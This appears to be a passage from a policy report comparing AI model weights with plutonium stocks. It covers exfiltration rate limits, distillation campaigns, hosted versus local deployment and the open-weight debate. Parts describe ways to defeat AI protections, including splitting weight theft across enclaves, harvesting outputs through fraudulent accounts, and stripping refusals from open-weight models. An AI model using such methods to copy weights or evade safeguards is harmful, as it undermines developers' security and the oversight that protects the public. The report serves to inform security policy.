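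Anthropic disputed the report's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had done them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment. Outside reviewers could easily miss a defence that a company keeps secret or a weakness that only its staff know about, so it is uncertain whether a company is slightly above or below SL3. The difference matters for protection against criminal groups, but a company anywhere near SL3 is well short of what it needs to stop a state.

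According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not expect them to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of stopping these attackers.

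The same report lists ten of Anthropic's controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, limits on outgoing traffic, and physical security keys for staff. It contains caveats about six of them, but ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic removed these from the public version without saying which controls they concern. Outsiders therefore know which measures exist but not how well they work. It is reasonable to keep weak points secret, and states do the same with the details of their plutonium defences, but the public then has to rely on the company's own judgement.

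Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April, after managers concluded that the risks were growing faster than the defences. The company reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at firms that label its data had used a flaw to reach models they were not supposed to use. One was Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the gap the day it found out, and nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

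CBS News reports in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) that in September researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Rao (2026) writes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme. Getting into a company's systems does not necessarily give an attacker access to its weights, which should have further layers of protection. Still, a small team is much closer to RAND's weaker attackers than to a state agency.

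### How limiting traffic buys time

An AI company cannot lock its weights away as a plutonium owner can, because the machines that run them must be connected to customers. The company may use many data centres, some owned by other firms. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects protection to become harder as it adds computers from providers whose security varies.

The weights themselves do not have to leave, however. Customers need only the model's answers, which are tiny in comparison. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose hardware that physically limits how much data can leave an enclave each second, even if an attacker controls all the software inside. The shortest time in which a thief could send out a whole model is

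time = size of the weights in bits ÷ outgoing bits per second

Sending one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. The last column of the table shows how many servers could send their normal output through each connection, assuming each server produces 4,000 word-pieces a second at four bytes each.

| Outgoing limit | Time to send 1 terabyte | Servers it can support |
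|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 78,000 |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 7,800 |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 780 |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 78 |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 7 |

The limit on transfer speed delays a thief, as a vault wall does. If security staff need a week to notice and stop a suspicious transfer, a limit of 10 megabits a second gives them just enough time, while one of 100 megabits does not. Stopping a transfer partway is also worthwhile, because a model missing a large part of its weights is of little use.

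A slow enough limit on outgoing data could protect a model even if nobody noticed the theft. At half a megabit a second, a terabyte takes about 185 days to send. Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by about half a year, so an equally good model might be available for free by the time the thief finished. The delay would not help if others took much longer to match the model's most dangerous abilities. A thief could halve the wait by storing the weights at half the precision.

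A company with many customers cannot set the limit so low. If it ran 1,000 servers behind one connection, their answers would need 128 megabits a second. If it set the limit a fifth higher to cope with busy periods, a thief who used only the spare capacity, about 26 megabits a second, could send out a terabyte in under four days without slowing the service.

The company could divide the 1,000 servers into 125 enclaves of eight, each with its own limit. A thief who controlled one enclave and used the spare fifth of its limit would need more than a year to copy the weights. But every enclave would hold a full copy of the weights and need its own protection. A thief who got into all 125 could take a different part of the model from each and finish in under four days.

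Traffic limits also depend on the output being much smaller than the model, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. Text meets this condition, but a service that generates video sends out far more data. The draft standard says each company should choose a limit to suit its models and the attackers it expects. The standard's network does not have to serve paying customers, since it has no outside connections. A company could use such a network for a model it kept for its own research, but would have to copy the weights to less secure machines before selling access.

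Special hardware, still a research goal, might eventually reduce this conflict. RAND suggests a device that would hold the weights and let users run the model without being able to read them, much as banks use sealed devices to protect encryption keys. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also proposes such hardware, and describes protecting weights from the strongest attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

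### Is stronger protection worth the cost?

Stronger protection would slow a company down. Rosen told the Financial Times that AI companies would have to isolate their systems, check their suppliers more closely and restrict what employees can access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could delay new models. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026 and paused most new features, even though it was not trying to reach SL5.

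Under the SL5 requirements, researchers could no longer try out code directly on the most advanced models, and some staff would have to report their travel and accept restrictions on later jobs. Thiergart and colleagues warn that training a model across several sites might become impossible, because any transfer above the traffic limit would have to be made on encrypted drives. They also question whether companies could legally monitor staff closely enough in states such as California and Illinois.

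Critics of such spending can point out that weights lose much of their value within months, while a building of this kind takes years to plan. A company that slowed down to protect its models might also fall behind a less careful competitor, whose equally capable model would be easier to steal. Rivals could still learn from a protected model by distillation.

Thieves can also steal the methods used to train a model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied how companies could protect these methods, which exist in code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. They consider the methods harder to protect than weights, which a company can keep on a few secure servers. Better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a thief who learned a rival's methods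 could save a lot of money. This weakens the case for guarding weights but doesn't remove it, because that thief would still have to pay for a training run, whereas someone who stole the weights could use the model immediately.

The argument that weights soon lose their value applies mainly to models that others have already matched, and much less to a new model with unusual abilities in hacking or biology. Thiergart and colleagues focus mainly on a company whose models are close to automating AI research. They expect such a company to earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access, in which case withholding those models from customers would cost it less.

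A simple calculation helps explain why companies may still spend too little. Protection is worth buying if

fall in the yearly chance of theft × cost of a theft > yearly cost of protection

Suppose that spending $1 billion a year on protection reduces the chance of theft from 10 percent to 2 percent. The spending is worthwhile if a theft would do more than $12.5 billion of damage (1 ÷ 0.08). If a theft would cost the company $5 billion in lost business and do another $20 billion of harm to other people, the protection would be worthwhile for society but would lose the company money. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well, but for the most dangerous models the gap between the company's loss and the total harm is likely to be large. Governments own most of the world's plutonium and answer to the people a theft would threaten, so they have less reason to ignore the harm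 to the public.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", as Mehta reports. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and security expertise with the companies. This help would reduce their costs and fill some of the gaps in staff vetting. But a rule requiring SL5 for every frontier model would keep all of them off the internet, so governments would first have to decide which models are dangerous enough to justify that.

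## Can others have the benefits without holding the material?

A stock is easier to guard when few people need to hold it. Countries can use nuclear power without holding separated plutonium, and customers can use a hosted model without holding its weights. A reactor's owner still ends up with plutonium in the spent fuel. Customers of a hosted model receive only its answers, although a rival can use those answers to train its own model.

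### Running reactors on supplied fuel

A country that wants nuclear electricity can buy finished uranium fuel and store the spent fuel, so it needs neither an enrichment plant nor a reprocessing plant. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, write that the United States pursues such arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel for light-water reactors and agree not to enrich uranium. Most countries with reactors have managed without reprocessing, but France and Japan use it to make reactor fuel, so Klyman and Piliero's claim that it has no peaceful purpose goes too far.

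A country that runs a reactor on supplied fuel still accumulates plutonium in the spent fuel. A large reactor discharges about 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which at 1 percent plutonium contains 200 kg, or 25 significant quantities. The fission products protect the plutonium, but a country that later built a reprocessing plant would already have the raw material. A supplier can remove this risk by taking the spent fuel back, as Russia agreed to do for the reactor it built at Bushehr in Iran, but few suppliers want other countries' waste.

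### Japan's plutonium abroad

Japan owns a large stock of separated plutonium but keeps less than a quarter of it at home. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gives these figures for the end of 2025. The last column shows each figure divided by 8 kg.

| Location | Plutonium owned by Japan (tonnes) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 21.7 | 2,710 |
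| France | 12.8 | 1,600 |
| Japan | 9.9 | 1,240 |
| Total | 44.4 | 5,550 |

Japanese electricity companies sent spent fuel to Britain and France, where reprocessing plants separated out the plutonium. The companies still own the plutonium, which is supposed to be returned to Japan as MOX fuel, ready to load into a reactor.

A country that owns plutonium held abroad cannot simply order it back. Hansard (1999) records a British minister's account of who has a say in returning Japan's plutonium from Britain. Britain and Japan exchanged letters in 1978 about returning the material. The United States also has rights over any transfer, because the plutonium came from uranium enriched in American plants. Its 1988 agreement with Japan requires an armed escort ship or other security measures that the United States accepts. The plan in 1999 was to send two armed British transport ships together so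 that each could protect the other.

In 2025 Kansai Electric, which runs the Takahama power station, received about 1.3 tonnes of its plutonium from France as 32 fuel assemblies. Each assembly held about 40 kg, or five significant quantities. Japan counts this plutonium as separated until a reactor irradiates it, and the IAEA's conversion time for unirradiated mixtures is only one to three weeks. Making the fuel abroad shortens the period in which Japan holds usable plutonium, but a risk remains between delivery and use.

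The stock abroad is shrinking slowly. Japan's reactors used no plutonium in 2025. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects them to use 0.7 tonnes in the financial year 2026, and at that rate the 34.5 tonnes abroad would last almost 50 years. The Rokkasho plant may also start adding to the stock at home. Assuming the highest planned output from Rokkasho, the commission projects 45 tonnes by March 2029. The commission has asked the companies to reduce their holdings, but they have missed such targets before. In 1997 they planned to use MOX fuel in 16 to 18 reactors by 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *Japan's Misguided Plutonium Policy*. Four of the reactors now running can use it.

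The plutonium in Britain is the hardest to use because Britain no longer has a MOX plant. According to the industry body JAIF, Japanese companies plan to get around this by swapping ownership. A company that has a suitable reactor but whose plutonium is in Britain can exchange it for another company's plutonium in France, where a factory can turn it into fuel. European owners have done the same. IPFM's *United Kingdom takes ownership of German plutonium in title swap* (2012) describes how Britain took ownership of four tonnes of German plutonium stored in Britain and made an equal amount available to Germany in France, so no plutonium had to cross the Channel. But swaps leave the amount in Britain unchanged, so Japan will eventually have to move it, pay Britain to take it, or find another way to dispose of it.

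### Why a country might still want its own stock

Keeping Japan's plutonium in Britain and France benefits other countries because Japan could not quickly turn it into weapons. Britain and France gain little from holding it, since both already have nuclear weapons and large plutonium stocks of their own. Yet Japan has spent more than thirty years building its own reprocessing plant.

The Japanese government's stated reason for reprocessing is that it makes better use of resources. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission estimates that 1,000 kg of spent fuel can yield about 100 kg of MOX fuel and 130 kg of fuel from recovered uranium. The extra fuel matters to a country that imports nearly all its energy, but it is poor value at current prices. An official estimate from 2011 put the cost of MOX fuel at roughly ten times that of the uranium fuel it replaces. A reprocessing plant also gives power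 stations somewhere to send spent fuel before their storage pools fill up.

A domestic stock also keeps a weapons option open, whether or not the government wants one. The IAEA found no sign in 2025 that Japan had diverted any material, but other countries cannot be sure that a later government will not divert any.

Foreign supply can also fail for political reasons. In the 1970s Iran bought a share in Eurodif, a French enrichment plant, but received no enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution. Iranian officials have since cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at home. To reduce such fears, the IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply. Most countries accept the remaining risk because sellers compete and buyers can store spare fuel.

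### What hosted access keeps apart

With hosted access, the provider can check who the customer is, screen every request, refuse some and close the account. A fuel supplier has much less control. It can refuse the next delivery, but a reactor it has just supplied will run for a year or more, and the supplier has no say in how people use the electricity.

Hosted access also leaves the customer with nothing like spent fuel. A customer who has received a million answers still has no part of the weights, so the provider has nothing to collect. In this respect, hosted access separates use from possession more completely than nuclear power does.

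In another respect, providing a model's answers separates the benefits from the danger much less cleanly than providing a reactor's electricity, because the answers themselves can be harmful. Nobody can make a bomb from a reactor's electricity, but Klyman and Piliero point out that the same AI system that helps scientists develop drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

Two cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) show how hard it is to tell legitimate use from misuse. Two researchers used Claude to design or alter toxins, which can be useful in medicine, as part of what looked like state-supported programmes. Anthropic had designed its biological safety filter to stop novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential. The filter could not determine an expert's purpose, and it let most of the work through. Anthropic eventually banned the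 accounts for getting around its regional restrictions. It concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biology help only to users it had vetted.

A provider that keeps the weights still gives customers access to dangerous abilities, but it can decide who may use them and withdraw access when it learns more. It loses this control once a customer has the weights.

### How distillation works

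A company can also permanently acquire some of the abilities of a stronger hosted model by distillation. It writes a large set of tasks, such as programming problems, and sends them to the hosted model, the teacher. It filters out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works. Then it trains its own model, the student, to produce the answers that remain.

This is ordinary training, except that the text to predict comes from the teacher. For a task *x* and an answer made up of the word-pieces *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ, the student's error is

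*L* = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

Each *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next word-piece, given the task and the answer so far. With natural logarithms, a word-piece the student gives a 50 percent probability adds 0.69 to the error, and one it gives 90 percent adds 0.11. Reducing the error therefore makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. With enough varied tasks, the student also gets better at tasks that were not in the set.

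Distillation does not copy the original model's weights, and the new model can have a different design and size. Its developer still needs a base model, chips and skilled staff, so distillation gives much less than stealing the weights would. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use.

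Nothing comparable happens when a country burns supplied fuel, because the electricity carries no information about how to make more fuel. The spent fuel contains plutonium, but plutonium is physical, so inspectors can count it and the supplier can take it away, neither of which is possible with a million saved answers.

### The campaigns of 2026

According to Lawfare, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said in February 2026 that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' outputs in coordinated campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. These three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the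 new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September. The periods differ, so the table also gives a daily average.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
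| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These figures count all exchanges, not just those that became training examples. Z.ai used many of its exchanges to tidy up answers it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. They also saved at least some of those answers for training.

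The figures also come from a company that competes with those it accuses. OpenAI has made a similar accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI go further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), naming six companies and calling distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies' details need some caution, because they list GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025.

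China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power. The ministry is right that the method is common, but that does not answer the more specific charge of using fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

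The traffic limits that protect weights from theft do not help here, because Alibaba's 151 million answers left through the connection meant for customers. If they averaged 2,000 word-pieces at four bytes each, they would take up about 1.2 terabytes, more than a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight.

### How much ability passes over?

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning that Claude Opus 4.8 writes before it answers, and another on summaries of that reasoning. The student trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, and the other solved 71.8 percent. Because both learned from Claude, the gap of 8.6 points measures only what the full reasoning adds, not the whole effect of distillation. The results suggest that hiding the reasoning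 makes distillation less effective but does not prevent it.

Anthropic also found that distillation can help a student model progress towards dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, even if the collected answers contain little about either. General reasoning seems to carry over between subjects. Distillation does not transfer the teacher's safeguards, so the student may answer requests the teacher would refuse.

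Results outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. According to Anthropic, Z.ai collected answers about hacking from another American company's best model before releasing GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that later turned Firefox fixes into working exploits. Those answers may have contributed to that ability, but Z.ai also trained the model in other ways, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. An article in Just Security puts the average gap between Chinese models and the American frontier at about seven months since 2023, and cites the Brookings Institution's suggestion that distillation may partly explain how Chinese companies get so close with far less computing power. If distillation passed on all of a model's abilities, the gap should be much smaller, since a company can start collecting answers on the day a model comes out.

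### Can a provider stop it?

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have reduced distillers' data collection by around 90 to 99 percent. The company now restricts access to Claude's reasoning, blocks attempts to extract it, and tightens the limits on accounts that keep trying.

A fall of that size may still leave a lot. It would leave between 1.5 million and 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, and the three campaigns that alarmed Anthropic in February totaled 16 million. Anthropic achieved significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Distillers can also move to a less protected model. Z.ai gave up on Anthropic's Fable because it had stronger safeguards against hacking, then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and the other company's model.

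Blocking distillers also costs a company money, because distillers pay for what they use. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and described the lost revenue as meaningful. A company under more financial pressure might prefer not to look closely for them.

### What recipients object to

These defences also cause problems for honest customers. Anthropic's filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, according to 许, so a business that sends a million requests a day could have up to 1,000 blocked by mistake and would still have to pay for them. To protect Claude's reasoning, Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation on several models, which forced some developers to change their software. Anthropic acknowledged that such editing has legitimate uses.

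The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. This could do more damage to trust, because a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without an error message. A reactor operator can measure the fuel it receives, but a hospital or ministry often has no correct answer to compare with the model's.

Hosted access also exposes a customer's work to the provider. One of the toxin researchers used Claude to write quarterly progress reports and keep the descriptions vague, and Anthropic could see both the reports and the instruction to obscure them. The customer requests that DeepSeek forwarded to Claude included live passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic notes that AI providers can now see things about real-world threats that governments cannot, and it shares some of what it finds with the authorities.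 This helps catch criminals, but a foreign government may see it as a reason to keep its officials off the service. A reactor fuel supplier learns much less, because it can't tell from the uranium what the people using the electricity are planning.

A sudden cut-off is the other main worry, and users of Claude models experienced one in June 2026. A country that loses its fuel supplier usually has months to find another, but a hosted model stops as soon as the provider closes the account. Customers cannot stockpile answers to questions they have not yet asked. They can prepare by testing a second provider's model and keeping their software compatible with it. But if both providers are American, a single US government order could cut off both. Running an open-weight model on the customer's own machines avoids the problem, but these models are usually less capable.

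### Weights in secured data centres abroad

A provider could reduce some of these objections by placing its model in a guarded data centre in the recipient's country. The weights would stay encrypted except inside protected chips, and the chips would run only software the provider had approved. Requests would not have to leave the country. AI companies already run their models in other firms' data centres, so the difference would be that a foreign government had power over the building.

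Whoever controls the encryption key controls whether the service continues. If the chips had to obtain a fresh key from the provider every day, the provider could still end the service within a day. If the recipient held the key, it could keep the model running against the provider's wishes, but then only the approved software would prevent it from taking the weights.

The parties could also split the key into three shares, any two of which are enough to rebuild it. The provider, the recipient and a neutral organisation could each hold one share.

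| Arrangement | Who can stop the service | What the recipient needs to get the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted from the provider's country | Provider | A successful theft abroad |
| Local data centre, provider holds the key | Provider or recipient | A way to break the chips' protection |
| Local data centre, key in three shares | Recipient, or the other two together | The same, or a second share and a way around the approved software |
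| Recipient has its own copy | Recipient | Nothing |

If the key were split among the provider, the recipient and a neutral organisation, the provider could not stop the service on its own, because the other two could rebuild the key. The recipient could always stop it by switching off the power. The arrangement would give recipients the most protection against a cut-off without giving them a copy of the weights. It depends on finding an organisation that both sides trust and on chips that can resist a government with years of physical access. The makers of current chips do not promise such resistance.

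A local data centre would reverse the arrangement for Japan's plutonium. Japan's material is with countries that gain little by taking it, whereas the data centre would put the weights within reach of the government that is not supposed to have them. A government that seized the building and defeated the protection on a single server would have the whole model. The risk would grow with the number of host countries. If each of 20 host countries carried an independent 1 percent risk of loss per year, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be about 18 percent.

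A recipient would also want the data centre to hide its requests from the provider, but the provider detects distillation from patterns in those requests. Software inside the data centre could screen the requests and report only suspicious patterns. The recipient would have to trust that the software reported nothing else, and the provider would have to trust that nobody had learned to evade it. Until chips can resist attacks by whoever hosts them, local data centres seem reasonable for close allies, or for models that open-weight models have nearly matched, but a poor choice for the most dangerous models.

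Countries could also own a project jointly instead of each holding a copy of the model weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together at a few heavily secured facilities. An international AI agency would promote access to the technology and check that countries followed safety rules, and only countries that complied could import advanced chips. Joint ownership would let members negotiate guarantees of access, and it would require fewer sites than building a data centre in every country. But members would still depend on whichever country hosted the machines, much as Iran depended on France for its share of Eurodif, and countries outside the alliance would still be customers.

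## What happens when weights are published?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and keep a copy, so users no longer depend on a provider. No state has handed separated plutonium to the public, but AI companies routinely publish weights, including those of models only months behind the frontier. Most of these models are harmless and many are useful, but a developer that wrongly judges a dangerous model safe cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

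### Who publishes weights in late 2026

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model. According to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, Kimi K3 narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to first place in a public ranking for web programming.

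Not everyone who can download such a model can run it. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2,800 GB, so it needs 15 chips with 192 GB of memory each, which means two eight-chip servers. At half a byte per weight, it fits on one server. A medium-sized company can afford that, while people at home have to use smaller models.

Western companies publish strong models too. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, October 2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to the Chinese models.

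The supply of new open-weight models may not last. Meta was long the main American publisher of weights, but *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment that one of Meta's models "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for both more openness and more control over AI, and Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance them (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). In October the Chinese government proposed export controls that would cover deploying some models abroad but not using them through a hosted service (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

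### What the developer gives up

A company that hosts a model can refuse a request, watch how people use the model, correct its faults and withdraw it. If the company publishes the weights, it loses these powers over the copies that people download.

The developer of a published model never sees users' requests, because the model runs on other people's machines. Providers of closed models can, at least in theory, monitor for harmful uses, according to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank. Further training can also remove a published model's refusals. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers defeated the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested.

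Researchers found thousands of servers running open-weight models outside the big platforms' controls, and hundreds of cases in which someone had removed the safeguards, Vicens reports in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*. Some people remove refusals for research or because they find them annoying, so these findings do not show how much harm was done, and the developers would not know whether any was.

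A fault is much harder to correct once a model's weights are published. If a hosted model turns out to give dangerous advice, its provider can replace it for every customer overnight. A developer that has published the weights can only offer a corrected version. Careful users will install it, but anyone who wants the dangerous advice will keep the old one.

Meta discovered in 2023 that it could not recall a leaked model. It had offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, only to researchers it approved. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model kept spreading, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. That July, Meta itself published the next version, Llama 2. The leak is evidence that recall fails, but we can learn little from it about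 how dangerous publication is, because LLaMA was weak by today's standards.

Plutonium can be recalled. In 2016 Japan shipped about 330 kg of it, or 41 significant quantities, from a research site to the United States, and once the ship had left, Japan no longer had that plutonium.

### The case for publication

Kimi K3 alarmed Washington, and the Trump administration considered measures including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the government not to restrict open weights. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

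The signatories argue that published weights let outsiders find a model's flaws. A researcher with the weights can study the model's internal workings and repeat an experiment years later on the same model. If a provider only hosts the model, it decides what researchers may try and can retire the model halfway through a study. The Waterloo researchers could tamper with 21 models because the developers had published the weights.

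The letter's comparison of this with open-source software, which volunteers inspect and repair, is only partly right. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, objects that openness usually makes software safer but lets users of a model remove its safety measures. A programmer can also read source code and find the faulty line, which nobody can do with a trillion weights. Outside research therefore improves the next model more than it repairs the published one.

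Open weights also give customers more choice. A business can run a cheap model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign the letter, but he agreed in a reply on the company's website that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

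For many governments, independence matters more than price. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a count in which only 30 countries had public cloud regions with AI chips. China and the United States had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52. Countries that can't train a frontier model can still adapt a published one. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects built wholly or partly on Mistral's models, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, extends the argument to activists resisting authoritarian governments.

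The Centre for Future Generations warns that if Europe relied on Chinese weights, it would only swap one dependency for another. That is true of future versions, which a Chinese company could decide not to publish, and the company may also have trained its model to avoid subjects that Beijing dislikes. But the company cannot switch off a copy that a European ministry has already downloaded.

The signatories' last main argument is that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. A hospital with its own copy of a model, for example, can look for weaknesses in its computers without revealing them to an outside company. The signatories add that closed models are not automatically safe, because thieves can steal them and a fault in one could affect everyone who relies on it.

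Amodei doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone produce a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The Next Web notes that Anthropic spent June arguing that restrictions hurt defenders. Both claims can be true, because defences against hacking improve faster than defences against disease. Whether publishing weights favours defenders therefore depends on which dangerous abilities the model has.

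Both sides have money at stake. Open-weight models could increase chip sales for companies like Nvidia, as Shepard (2026) notes in Fortune. The White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, so Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors faced restrictions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that Anthropic's worry about China is more about national policy than safety, since the company sells its models to American defence customers.

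### Could restriction make people less safe?

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that if governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, people who wanted them will turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services, or suppliers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI, while the risk might hardly fall.

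The evidence that people evade restrictions comes from products other than model weights. After the United States limited chip exports to China, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. Because these products already existed, the cases do not show what would happen if a developer never published its most dangerous model, since nobody outside the company would have a copy to pass around.

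The argument is therefore stronger for models that are already public than for models that developers have yet to release. Forbidding American businesses to use Kimi K3 would not remove copies from criminals' computers, and Amodei opposes such a ban partly because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

Gomes would build controls into new chips, which would keep signed records of large training runs and regularly report that they were following the rules. Models at about today's frontier would run only on approved machines that prevented unauthorised copying. That rule is hard to reconcile with openness, since people could not freely download and share those models. Gomes also accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, and that chips without these controls will stay in use for years. An ordinary published weights file would run on those chips.

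### The case against publication

The main objection is that publication cannot be undone, whereas a developer that withholds a model can still publish it later. Waiting is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *b* × *t*

where *p* is the chance that the model is seriously dangerous, *d* is the chance that testing during the delay would reveal it, and *H* is the harm that publishing a dangerous model would cause. On the other side, *b* is what the public loses for each month without the weights, and *t* is the number of months. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of danger, testing would find it half the time, and the harm would be $20 billion. The left side is then $100 million. If the public loses $20 million a month, a delay of up to five months is justified. If the chance of danger is only 0.01 percent, the left side falls to $1 million, which justifies waiting a day and a half.

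The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That can work for a hosted model, whose provider can act after the first serious incident. The developer of a published model could not undo the release by then. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that people may discover a dangerous ability only after the model is public.

Publishing weights also removes one way of discovering harm. Anthropic found the researchers who were using Claude to design toxins because their requests passed through its systems. If the researchers had used a published model, the company would have had nothing to report to the authorities. The lack of known disasters from open-weight models is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed a disaster and traced it to a model.

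A single developer can also override the caution of all the others by publishing. Suppose five companies hold equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging its own safe to publish. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The most optimistic company therefore tends to decide for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

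But it also reduces what one careful company can achieve by withholding its weights. If someone else publishes an equally capable model about six months later, as the recent lag suggests, withholding gives defenders only those extra months, and the company gives up the benefits of publication during that time.

### What would each side have to show?

*Responsibility follows control*, a blog post by a supporter of open weights, describes the disagreement as being about when the risks justify restricting a release. That question can only be answered separately for each model.

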